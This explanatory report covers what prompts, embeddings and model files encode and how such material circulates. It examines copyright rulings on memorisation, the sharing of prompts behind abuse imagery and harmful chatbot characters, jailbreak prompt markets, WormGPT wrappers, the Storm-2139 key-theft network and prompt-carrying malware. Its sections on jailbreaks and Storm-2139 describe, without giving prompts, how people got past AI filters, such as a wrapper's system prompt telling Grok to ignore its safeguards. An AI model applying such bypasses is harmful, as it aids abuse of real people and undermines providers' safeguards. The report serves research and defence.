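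The recipient's graphics card can generate a frame in 6.2 milliseconds, fast enough for smooth video. The sender needs far longer because fitting a frame takes many rounds of 150 milliseconds each. The first frame of a scene takes 25 minutes, and each later frame that is fitted takes over a minute. The system therefore suits recorded films but not live broadcasts.

A Promptus prompt is a compressed video file that only someone with the right model can open. A service that treated it as harmless text because engineers call it a prompt would overlook the video it encodes.

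### From a plain prompt to a whole model

Even a written prompt can contain its whole output. Someone could type "Repeat the following recipe" above the full text of a pancake recipe, and the model would only copy it. Other prompts fall between that and "write a pancake recipe" because they give the ingredients but leave the wording to the model, much as the Oxford prototype did with the newspaper article.

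A learned embedding can be far smaller than the full grid in Promptus. One that replaces a single word in the prompt needs only 1,024 numbers, or 4,096 bytes at 32 bits each. About 4,000 characters of plain text take up the same space, so by size alone the embedding could hold a page of writing. A language model can reproduce that page only if someone finds numbers that make it do so.

A LoRA uses the same method as Promptus but changes the model instead of the prompt. A model's weights are arranged in large grids, and a LoRA stores a correction to each grid as the product of two thin grids. For a grid of 3,072 by 3,072 weights and an *r* of 16, the correction takes (3,072 + 3,072) × 16 = 98,304 numbers instead of 9.4 million. Correcting 100 such grids at two bytes per number takes about 20 megabytes.

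If somebody trains a LoRA on photographs of the café's cat, a prompt of a few words can produce a picture of that cat on a beach. The LoRA file holds the cat's appearance, and the prompt supplies only the setting. By the counting argument, a 20-megabyte LoRA also has room for about 20 one-megabyte photographs, so a badly trained one could reproduce some of its training pictures almost unchanged.

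| What the sender passes on | Size in these examples | What the recipient's model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Under 300 bytes | Almost all the detail |
| Prompt that quotes its output | As long as the output | Only the copying |
| Learned embedding | 4 kilobytes for one word's place, 315 for a full grid | General knowledge of how things look |
| LoRA | About 20 megabytes | Everything except the subject or style |
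| Full model | About 16 gigabytes, including the part that converts the prompt into numbers | Nothing |

All five can appear in the same chat, and users may not care which is which. The difference matters to regulators because a rule about "prompts" would cover both a sentence about a cat and a fitted grid that holds one particular film frame.

### Text that the model has memorised

A short prompt can sometimes make a model reproduce a long text that existed before the model did. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the definition of memorisation that much of the legal debate uses. A model has memorised a piece of training data if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. The article distinguishes memorisation from extraction, in which a user sets out to get the copy, and from regurgitation, in which the model outputs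 the copy whether or not the user wanted it. On this view, memorisation happens during training, and the prompt only causes the model to output what it has already memorised.

One way to test for it, known as the adversarial compression ratio, compares the length of the text with that of the shortest prompt that produces it:

ratio = (tokens in the text) / (tokens in the shortest prompt that yields it exactly)

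If a ten-token prompt produces a 200-token verse, the ratio of output length to prompt length is at least 20, and the words must have come mainly from the weights. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible ten-token prompts and 10<sup>1,000</sup> possible 200-token texts, so the match is unlikely to be luck. A prompt that quotes the verse in full gives a ratio below 1. The test can mislead when a text follows a simple rule. For example, "Count from 1 to 1,000" produces a long output that the model didn't need to copy from a book.

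The model's own probabilities give a finer measure. If the model assigns a text *x* the probability *P*(*x* | *p*) after the prompt *p*, then software built for the purpose can single out that text with about

−log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*x* | *p*)

extra bits. Take a verse of 100 tokens, which fills about 3,200 bits as plain text. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 25 per cent, the sender needs 200 bits in addition to the prompt. If each has a probability of 99 per cent, the sender needs fewer than two. In that second case an ordinary user who simply asks for the verse will get it word for word about 37 per cent of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>), while in the first the chance is about one in 10<sup>60</sup>.

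Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, consider whether something that might produce a work is a copy of it, a question copyright law has never had to decide. Researchers have recently extracted verbatim or nearly verbatim text of some copyrighted works from some language models, which is evidence that the weights encode those works in some form. But the same model may produce the work on one attempt and not on the next. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract, which they consider unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several lawsuits over training. Grimmelmann's article goes further and argues that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it, however the surrounding system behaves.

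### Where two courts placed the copy

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a model contains the works it was trained on, and they reached opposite conclusions.

In the Munich case, GEMA, a society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could recite lyrics by its members. The Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November that the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in its answers were both reproductions, according to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (2025). An exception for text and data mining covered the copies OpenAI made while preparing its training material, but not the memorisation.

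OpenAI argued that GEMA should have to identify specific data inside the model. The court rejected this argument, as Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data, very simple questions had brought them out, and the texts were too long and complex for coincidence. According to the law firm CMS, it did not matter that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters, because the model could still reproduce them in recognisable form. The court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the model, as translated in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

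The counting argument supports that inference. A question that names a song is too short to contain its lyrics, so any lyrics in the output must have come from the weights or from something else the system consulted. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, a critical commentary, calls the outputs "decidedly underwhelming". The longest passages it mentions were just over 70 words of "Über den Wolken" and 25 consecutive words of "36 Grad", and some songs yielded as few as 15 words, mixed with invented lines. If a seven-word question produced the 25-word passage, the output was about 3.6 times as long as the prompt. That suggests the model had memorised the passage, but it is weak evidence that it had memorised the whole song.

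In the London case, the picture agency Getty Images accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion on its photographs. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped this claim during the trial because there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain. One remaining question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. On 4 November the High Court ruled that it was not. In the passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judge found that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights are the product of patterns learned in training.

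The size of the model makes this plausible for nearly all the pictures. According to Wu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion learned from 5.85 billion pairs of images and text, and the version they used has 867 million weights. At 16 bits per weight, that leaves

867 million × 16 ÷ 5.85 billion ≈ 2.4 bits

for each training picture. No photograph fits in 2.4 bits. The weights can hold a few pictures only by holding almost nothing of the others, and what they retain best is whatever the training data repeats. Stable Diffusion had in fact produced images bearing Getty's watermark, for which the court found some trade mark infringement, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*.

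The two rulings conflict less about the technology than they seem to. The Munich court started with texts the model had recited and reasoned back to the weights, while the London judge started with the weights and asked whether they stored the works. The statutes also differed, since the German court was deciding whether a reproduction had taken place and the British court whether an article was an infringing copy. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the law blog IPKat, objects that courts may be giving too much weight to the technical form in which a model represents a work. It argues for finding a copy only where people can perceive the work through normal use of the medium.

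Neither approach transfers easily to a new picture made from a prompt and a seed. The lyrics were in the model's training data, but the picture of the cat with the sign did not exist until somebody ran the message. If a model counted as a copy of every picture it could produce on request, it would be a copy of harmful images that nobody has made yet. The Munich court avoided that result because the lyrics were a known original and a simple question was enough to reproduce them. Criminal statutes on images use different tests, some of which cover data that can be converted into a picture.

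The Munich court repeated its view in July 2026, when it ruled largely for GEMA against the AI music company Suno in a case about six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", as the German music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026). *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union magazine The Freelance, reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some detail and still count as copies. The comparison works for a memorised song, but a model's weights act as both the player and the recording, whereas an MP3 player contains no music of its own.

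None of these rulings is final. The Suno judgment was still open to appeal when laut.de reported it, and the OpenAI case is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. In London, the trial judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" because the point is "both novel and important", according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reported that the appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

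The European Union's highest court may not settle the matter soon. In a pending case about Google's Gemini chatbot, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court on 3 November 2026 to declare the questions about training inadmissible. One reason, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), was that nothing showed Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles.

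## Who shares prompts for harmful images and characters?

Hobbyists share prompts openly, mostly to learn from one another. Some people also share prompts for sexual images of real people, for CSAM and for chatbot characters that act out abuse. Researchers have found these prompts circulating alongside images, models and character files, but have not shown that prompts have replaced those files.

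### Ordinary sharing

A visitor to CivitAI who likes a picture of a lighthouse in a storm can copy the generation parameters beside it, change the lighthouse to a windmill and post the result. Beginners learn from this which words have an effect, and the original creator gets credit when others build on the picture.

The visitor may well already have the right model. Mächtle and colleagues found only seven different models among the 50 most-liked uploads on CivitAI in August 2025.

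Many image programs also write the generation parameters into the image file as text that an ordinary picture viewer doesn't display. Another user can open the file in the same program and load the settings. Anyone who shares the file therefore also shares the instructions for remaking the picture, unless someone removes the text first.

People also sell prompts. Mächtle and colleagues cite an estimate that the top 50 sellers on the online marketplace PromptBase sold about 45,000 prompts over nine months in 2022 for roughly $186,500, or about $4 each. Much of a prompt's value comes from the style it produces, which a buyer can apply to other subjects, so the seed of the seller's own picture matters less.

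The largest public collections come from researchers. *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) contains 14 million images made with Stable Diffusion, 1.8 million different prompts, and the seed and settings for each image. The researchers collected this material from a public server on the chat service Discord, where everyone could see the requests people typed. Other researchers can use it to study what people ask for and how wording affects the picture. Some of the images are sexual or violent. The collection includes scores that estimate how likely each prompt and image is to be unsafe, but leaves the filtering to whoever uses it.

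### What circulates in offender forums

IWF has twice examined the same forum on the dark web, which people reach through software that hides their identity. In September 2023, users posted 20,254 AI-generated images there. Analysts assessed the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and found that 2,978 broke UK law, according to IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023). Users of such forums also asked for particular images or models and exchanged advice on making them.

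They rarely put that advice into complete guides. IWF found two main guides, one about making images and one about making models, and a few shorter ones. Most of the know-how was scattered across individual posts. IWF suggests that long guides take too much effort to write while the technology is changing so quickly. By October 2023, it considered the image guide, which it had found in March, out of date.

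The best evidence about generation parameters comes from the second visit, which IWF's *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024) describes. Over 30 days in March and April 2024, analysts collected 12,148 different images from the forum, of which 3,512 were criminal. They then searched the image files for hidden text and found useful details in 1,675 of them (14 per cent), such as the prompt, seed, number of steps or model name. These details were sometimes enough to recreate the image perfectly or almost perfectly, though IWF does not say how often.

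The other 86 per cent contained nothing useful. IWF explains that people who make such images usually remove this text. It also warns that the 1,675 files may come from only a few people, because users tend to edit the hidden text of a whole set at once.

So most people posting on this forum removed the instructions for remaking their images before sharing them. Some may have shared their prompts in separate posts, which a search of image files would miss. But the parameters that IWF recovered were stored in the same image files they could be used to recreate.

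The same search suggests what a recipient would need besides the prompt and seed. IWF could identify the main model for 1,290 of the images. At least 897 of these (70 per cent) came from models that anyone could download. The rest may have come from models that offenders had trained on abuse images. Some makers also used add-on files that appeared to serve the same purpose, including ones for named children.

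Many makers also edit their images afterwards. The hidden text recorded face-swapping, enlargement and the use of Photoshop. A prompt and seed can reproduce only the picture before those changes, so the recipient would have to repeat every later step to get the version on the forum.

IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a larger and more skilled community. Users of dark web forums share their workflows and detailed instructions for making and using models. On the open web, sellers advertise images and courses. One user, who trains and shares add-on files and posts the results, had received more than 3,000 thanks on a single forum. This user said a 30-minute video had taken two weeks to make, so a single prompt and seed would not reproduce it.

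Users of these forums mostly avoid hosted models. IWF saw them warn one another that a provider could trace their requests, and some forums ban anyone who tries to make CSAM on a hosted service. Because these users prefer downloaded models, any parameters they do share should keep working.

Newer models may make the written prompt less important. IWF reports that some can produce a convincing likeness of a child from one reference photograph, without an add-on file. Because the photograph supplies the child's appearance, a sender who wanted someone else to repeat the process would have to share it as a file.

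### Two public episodes

In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across the social network X. The Verge reported that one post drew more than 45 million views in the roughly 17 hours before X removed it. In February, The New York Times reported that researchers had traced the images to the anonymous message board 4chan. Users there had made a game of getting past the filters of hosted image generators, and they shared wording that worked.

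The news site 404 Media found similar exchanges in a group on the messaging app Telegram, whose members recommended Microsoft's image generator, Designer. Microsoft told the site that it could not reproduce the explicit images but had strengthened its filters anyway. Designer may still have made them, since a filter may stop one attempt and miss the next.

Trading prompts helped a fairly small group make more images, and make them faster, than each member could have alone. The millions of people who saw the images on X saw ordinary image files and didn't need the prompts, which would have stopped working once Microsoft blocked that wording.

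In the second episode, the requests were public. From late December 2025, users of X replied to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, by asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress them or put them in revealing clothes. Grok posted the altered picture in the same conversation, where anyone could read the request and repeat it under another photograph. A study reported by the Guardian in January 2026 and cited by IWF estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

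These requests were a few words long and included no seed. The photograph supplied the person's face and pose, and the model generated the rest. Repeating the request under the same photograph would probably have produced an equivalent output, but few people had reason to because the finished picture was already there. The visible prompts mattered mainly because they showed onlookers how little they had to type.

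In mid-January, xAI said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Old requests could stay visible on X afterward, but xAI's filters determined whether they still worked.

The people making these requests on X posted under accounts that X could identify, while most offender forum users who discussed Grok thought it too risky. But in January 2026, IWF saw one forum user share 16 images and claim to have made them with Grok. Three were criminal under UK law, but IWF could not verify where they came from.

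### Characters for chatbots

Sharing prompts is far more central to chatbots that play a character. The creator describes the character's personality, history and way of speaking. The chat software gives this description to the language model before the user's first message, as a system prompt (standing instructions for the conversation). A harmless prompt might describe a gruff lighthouse keeper who answers in short sentences.

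Character.AI, a service where people use such characters, has more than 20 million active users and 18 million characters, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026). The study analysed 2,468 user-written character definitions from a set of 5,761,412.

Many of the writers are children. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) looked at introductions people posted in Character.AI's Discord community. Of 2,110 people who gave their age as under 18, 59 per cent said they had made at least one character. Community members are probably keener than the average user, so the share among all young users may be lower. In October 2025, Character.AI announced plans to ban under-18s.

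Some services keep a character's description on their own computers, while others let users download it as a file, often called a character card, and load it into a chat program with a model of their choice. The file may be plain structured text or a PNG image that shows the character's portrait and contains the description as hidden text. The picture in such a PNG may be innocent even when the hidden text is harmful.

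*Character Flaws*, which the network-analysis company Graphika published in March 2025, counted harmful characters on five of the most popular character sites. Graphika searched each site for relevant terms and recorded characters active on 31 January 2025. It also studied the 20,000 posts with the most engagement from each of eight Reddit forums about chatbots, and read public discussions on 4chan and Discord.

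They identified more than 10,000 characters that the creators had labelled as sexualised minors or that offered role-play involving them. Nearly all were on one site for sharing character files. On that site, 7,140 were labelled as sexualised girls and around 4,000 as underage characters in abuse scenarios. The other four sites together had just over 100. Characters depicting violent extremists or hateful stereotypes were much rarer, with no more than 50 on any site.

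The researchers didn't talk to the sexualised minor characters, so the counts show what creators advertised, not how often a model would play these characters. The true number could be higher, because Graphika found that many creators avoid the obvious words, and search terms miss their characters.

Several groups make these characters. People who already belonged to online communities that encourage eating disorders or self-harm took up chatbots early and wrote posts explaining how to build a "coach" that bullies its user into eating less. Fans of serial killers and mass shooters made romantic versions of them. The sexual role-play groups formed around the technology. In each group, Graphika found a few technically skilled members whose work the others could use without understanding how it worked.

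Their methods resemble those of hobbyists who share image prompts. They post character files, tips and jailbreak prompts on plain-text hosting sites, partly because old 4chan threads disappear. Some creators take requests or let others vote on the next character, and 4chan users have held weekly competitions since 2021. Descriptions sometimes name the language model that plays the character best, and one group keeps a ranking of models for this purpose.

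People who use a character file want a new but equivalent conversation each time. They don't need the seed, because they aren't trying to reproduce a recorded conversation.

People also share the outputs. Graphika found at least 500 transcripts of sexual role-play with child characters on the site that had the most such characters. Some users post transcripts, which people can read without a model, to show how a character works. Others post them to show off or as erotica for people to read.

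Images and characters have since begun to appear together. Over two months in 2025, analysts found AI-generated CSAM in 17 reports about one chatbot site, according to IWF. The site displayed some of the images in a gallery where users chose a character, and others behind the chat window. IWF did not have the legal power to test whether the chatbots had generated the images.

Regulators can make such a site harder to reach, but files that users have already downloaded still work. When eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, raised its expectations for protecting children, the file-sharing site with the highest counts in Graphika's research blocked or withdrew its service in Australia.

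### Test sets that include the seed

Safety researchers also publish prompts that lead to harmful images, because they need a common test for filters and models. In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave four image models prompts from several sources, including toxic sentences from 4chan and prompts from Lexica, a search engine for AI-generated pictures. Across models and prompts, 14.56 per cent of the images were unsafe. The researchers chose many of the prompts because they looked harmful, so this figure doesn't measure what share of the prompts on public sites is unsafe.

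I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) is the clearest case of a test set that also gives the seeds. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, which proposed a way to steer image models away from inappropriate content. They searched Lexica for words related to seven subjects, including violence, self-harm and sexual content, and kept 4,703 prompts that people had used. For each prompt, the set lists the seed, guidance scale and image size of the picture on Lexica.

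The researchers made ten images from each prompt with an early version of Stable Diffusion. Automatic classifiers flagged 39 per cent of the images as inappropriate. The prompt set is useful as a test in large part because many of its prompts contain no openly offensive language, so a filter that only checks for banned words would let them through.

Publishing the seeds lets other researchers start from the same noise and check whether a new safeguard changes the picture. Without the seeds, a safer-looking result might be due to chance. The researchers used prompts that were already public and did not write new ones that people could misuse.

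Still, a sorted list of prompts that produce harmful images is more convenient for a would-be abuser than a search engine with millions of mostly harmless pictures. Copies of the list also remain on other people's computers if the original site removes a picture. The people who typed the prompts never agreed to have them included in a test set. Once a set is public, developers can also tune their filters to its exact prompts, and a good score is then weaker evidence that the filters work.

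Leaving out the seeds would address only a small part of these objections. Suppose a prompt gives an inappropriate image on 39 per cent of attempts, the average in the I2P test. Ten attempts with different seeds then have about a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.61<sup>10</sup>), so anyone who wants an image of that general kind can try a few seeds. The published seed matters for reproducing one particular picture, which may be a serious concern if the picture shows a real person. A research group could share the seeds for pictures of real people only with vetted colleagues and publish the rest, with little effect on the test.

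### Have prompts replaced files?

The evidence shows that people share prompts and other generation parameters along with harmful images and models. None of the research described above shows people sending prompts or parameters instead of image files on any measurable scale.

These methods would probably miss a trade in prompts and seeds if it existed. IWF started with images and looked for parameters inside them, so it would have collected nothing from a group that sent only text. It also has no access to encrypted chats or private file-sharing networks, where it believes much of the exchange of models takes place. Graphika looked only at public content. A search of private messages that found no prompts or seeds would be stronger evidence that no such trade exists than the current lack of findings.

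Files will probably remain the usual choice, however. On the forum that IWF studied, a few regular creators made large batches of the images, while the AI threads started during the second visit drew 319,141 views. Many of those may be repeat views, but they suggest that far more users wanted to look at images than to make them. Newcomers often found the software daunting and asked for step-by-step help, so an image file is much more useful to them than a prompt and a seed.

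A sender has more reason to share prompts and seeds if they fear hash matching or believe that the law treats text more leniently. Records from seized devices could show whether anyone acts on these reasons. Investigators would need to find a message containing the prompt and seed on one person's computer and an image made from them on another's, with no sign that the image file had passed between the two people.

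## What do sellers of jailbreak prompts and makers of malware pass on?

A jailbreak prompt can be useful to far more people than the prompt and seed for one picture, because users can combine it with many different requests and don't need a seed. Many jailbreak prompts are free, so sellers mostly charge for a model that will answer, usually through a connection to somebody else's model with a prompt already in place. Some malware also contains a prompt and a way to reach a model, which writes the harmful code while the malware is running.

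### Free collections

One well-known collection, JailbreakChat, ran from early 2023 to 2024. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes the site's prompts as "universal", meaning that a user could add any harmful request to them. People uploaded prompts, which appeared on the site after a brief check. Logged-in users then voted each prompt up or down depending on whether it worked, and the site listed the prompts with the most net votes first. Users could change their votes later, so the score was a rough record of how well a prompt worked. The score probably fell slowly after a prompt stopped working, because old votes stayed until the voters came back to change them.

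*Do Anything Now* (2023), by Shen and colleagues, is the largest early study of such prompts and collected them from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. The first version identified 666 jailbreak prompts from a six-month period, according to *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023). The final version covered 1,405, from December 2022 to December 2023. One of the most effective had been online for more than 240 days, though a prompt can stay online long after it stops working.

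New prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later. But one family of prompts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. After reading the comments on Discord, Shen and colleagues suspected that its users had held the prompts back on purpose. A model's provider is less likely to notice a prompt that few people use.

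From September 2023, more of these prompts appeared on websites that packaged them with a language model, so visitors didn't have to copy a prompt into another service. People increasingly used the older communities to advertise these sites.

### What a subscription buys

Criminals were already selling chatbots of this kind. *Malla* (2024) examined 25 listings for them on nine underground marketplaces and forums between April and October 2023. The best-known service, WormGPT, cost €109 a month, and another cost $120 a month. Some sellers charged by the message. One charged $10 for 100 messages, or 10 cents each, and another charged 78 cents for 50, or about 1.6 cents each.

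The study found that these services ran on existing language models. The researchers learned from source code which models four of them used, and found jailbreak prompts in three. For three more services, they identified the likely model from its writing style. Several sellers used "uncensored" models, which lack the usual safeguards and may not need a jailbreak prompt.

The original WormGPT used GPT-J, an open-weight model. After it shut down, other sellers took over the name. A researcher quoted in TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* said it had become a "recognizable brand" for uncensored chatbots. One new version appeared on a crime forum in October 2024 and another in February 2025. Both were Telegram chatbots sold by subscription, according to Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models*.

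Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, got access to both versions. Both wrote phishing emails and password-stealing code on request, the news site CyberScoop reported. They ran on existing models, the October version on Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI, and the February version on xAI's Grok. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* quotes Cato as saying that the February version appeared to be "a wrapper on top of Grok". A wrapper is software that passes a user's messages to a model and returns the answers. This one also sent a system prompt with instructions to ignore Grok's safeguards, much as role-play services send a character's description.

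Subscribers were therefore paying for a hidden prompt and a connection to a model that the public could already use. Anyone who sees a prompt can copy it and pass it on, but a seller who keeps it on a server and sells only the answers can charge every month. Subscribers avoid opening an account with the model's provider in their own name, but they have little way of checking which model they are paying for.

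By November 2025 the market offered more, according to the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, read advertisements on English- and Russian-language forums. Almost every notable tool was advertised as helping with phishing, and many sellers offered a free version with ads and charged for extras such as image generation. Because these posts are advertisements, they are better evidence of what customers want than of how well the tools work.

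### Why jailbreak prompts expire

A jailbreak prompt for a hosted model can stop working at any time. If the provider notices many people sending similar text, it can train the model to refuse such prompts or add a filter to block them. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google did both after finding people misusing its Gemini models. An update made for some other reason can also break a prompt.

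Suppose each update has a one-in-four chance of breaking a prompt. The chance that the prompt survives four updates is then 0.75<sup>4</sup>, or about 32 per cent. A prompt sold as text alone may fail within months. A subscription is easier to sell because the seller can test the prompt after each update and replace it when necessary, without customers having to do anything.

Downloaded weights don't change, so a jailbreak prompt that works on them should keep its value. But people have less reason to buy one when they can download an uncensored model instead.

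### The Storm-2139 case

The clearest public account of a business reselling access to a hosted model comes from a lawsuit. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a customer to an online service, so anyone who has it can send requests as that customer. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group stole keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

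The group supplied two pieces of software to go with the keys. One was a program with a simple screen where a user could describe a picture. The other ran on a server that stood between the user and Microsoft. A request passed through these steps:

1. The user typed a prompt into the program, which sent it to the group's server.
2. The server forwarded the request to Microsoft's image service with a stolen key, so that it appeared to come from a paying customer.
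3. Microsoft's service returned either a picture or a notice that its filters had blocked the request.
4. The server saved any picture, recorded the prompt and sent the result back to the user.

Users needed no account or programming skills. According to Microsoft, the program was also designed to stop the image service from rewriting users' prompts, and it reported which prompts the filters had rejected. The group could use those reports to work out which prompts would get through. Its software could also remove the hidden label that identified a picture as AI-generated. Microsoft says the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

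Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139 and divides its members into three groups. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users made the images. Buyers also received detailed instructions for generating such content, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). The company left the prompts out of its court filings to keep them from spreading further.

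It is hard to tell how many people used the network. One person who emailed Microsoft's lawyers claimed that a single server had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft suspects that several of the emails its lawyers received came from members trying to blame one another, so the number may not be reliable.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia court, which let it seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It based its claims on laws against computer intrusion, bypassing copyright protection, trade mark infringement and racketeering, and on two rules of Virginia law.

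These claims mostly concern the stolen keys and the software, so the court would not have to decide whether a prompt is an image. The complaint even includes three unnamed users who apparently got into the service but made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules.

Microsoft could also disrupt the network without finding every copy of the software or instructions, because neither would produce an image without a working key. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases through June 2026, says the seizures cut off the group's income. It mentions no judgment against the defendants.

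### Resold access in 2026

Resold access has since become a concern in computer attacks too. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It explained that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

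The software lets AI models carry out an attack largely by themselves, though its developers meant it for authorised security tests. It still needs a model, and the NCSC's two sources of models correspond to downloaded weights and stolen or resold access to hosted models. The agency did not say how many attackers used each.

Martin writes that one of these programs was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October 2026. The NCSC said the programs exploit familiar weaknesses and give a typical attacker no new abilities, though they work faster and cost little to run. They also produce a lot of conspicuous activity on a network, so they are fairly easy to detect for now.

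### Malware that contains a prompt

Malware normally arrives with its harmful code already written. Since 2025, security companies have described programs that contain a prompt instead. When the program runs, it sends the prompt to a language model, receives code and executes it, usually without anyone checking it first.

LameHug, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL, is the best-documented example from a real attack. Ukraine's computer emergency team found that it arrived as an email attachment posing as an AI image generator, according to Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload*. The program invited victims to type prompts for pictures while it sent its own prompts in the background to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model hosted by Hugging Face. The model returned Windows commands that collected details of the computer and copied documents, and the program sent the results to the attackers.

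Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes these attacks to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. It identified them in June 2025 and says they were the first time it had seen malware consult a language model in a live operation. Its November report describes five families of malware that contain prompts:

| Malware | What the prompt is for | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
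| PROMPTSTEAL (LameHug) | Commands that collect system details and documents | Used in attacks |
| QUIETVAULT | A search for more secrets on the victim's computer, with AI tools already installed there | Used in attacks |
| FRUITSHELL | Misleading security software that uses a language model | Used in attacks |
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the malware's own code | Experimental |
| PromptLock | Scripts that find, copy and encrypt files | Experimental |

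Unlike the rest, FRUITSHELL has ordinary code, and its prompts target the defenders' model. PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University, though it looks like ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment.

PROMPTFLUX was unfinished when Google found it and couldn't yet break into a network or device. One version was meant to have Gemini rewrite the malware's entire code every hour. PROMPTFLUX requested the latest release of a Gemini model, so it could keep working after Google retired an older one. Its maker needed only equivalent output, which a newer model could supply. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the malware.

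The method may not have helped attackers much. In the incidents covered by *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, from the security company Wiz, the attackers could have generated the code beforehand, tested it and put it in the malware. Instead, according to Wiz, the malware requested code from a model each time it ran, so the code varied and sometimes failed, in part because the model refused the request. The requests probably also left records at the AI service, which could have used them to investigate the attackers or cut off their access.

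Evidence from 2026 suggests that attackers use AI more to prepare attacks than inside malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. It still refers to "early indicators" and proofs of concept.

The NCSC said in its annual report in November that it was "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). That forecast may also cover malware that doesn't contain prompts.

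### What defenders search for

Antivirus software has long relied on signatures, which are patterns of bytes found in known malware. A signature for the generated code is of little use here because the code isn't in the file when it arrives, and the model may write it differently each time.

Suppose a prompt requests a harmless script that lists the files in a folder. The script uses ten names for its variables and functions, and the model picks each from 20 suitable words. These choices alone allow 20<sup>10</sup>, or about 10 trillion, equivalent outputs, which all do the same thing. A signature based on the exact text of one would miss nearly all the others.

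The prompt, however, often stays the same in every copy of the malware, as does the API key if the program uses a hosted model that requires one. Both are hard to remove. Even the version of PROMPTFLUX meant to rewrite itself every hour had to keep its key and its rewriting instructions, because it needed them to produce the next version.

SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes two searches that researchers at the security company built on this idea. The first looks for API keys. Providers give their keys a recognisable format, and OpenAI's contain a fixed, encoded identifier, so a simple pattern-matching rule can find them. The researchers searched a year's worth of files on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for checking, and found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys.

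Most of those files were not malicious. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* explains that their developers had left a key inside by mistake. A key shows that a program may use a language model, but not what it uses the model for.

The second search therefore looks for prompts inside programs and has a small language model judge whether their purpose seems malicious. Together, the searches uncovered MalTerminal, which SentinelOne says may be the earliest known malware of this type. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. There is no evidence that anyone used it in an attack, according to The Hacker News (2025), and it may have been a demonstration or a tool for security testers.

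Once someone finds a key, the provider can also cancel it to stop the malware. Every copy that depends on that key then loses access to the model at once. Defenders can't stop generated code this way, because after blocking one version they still have to deal with the next.

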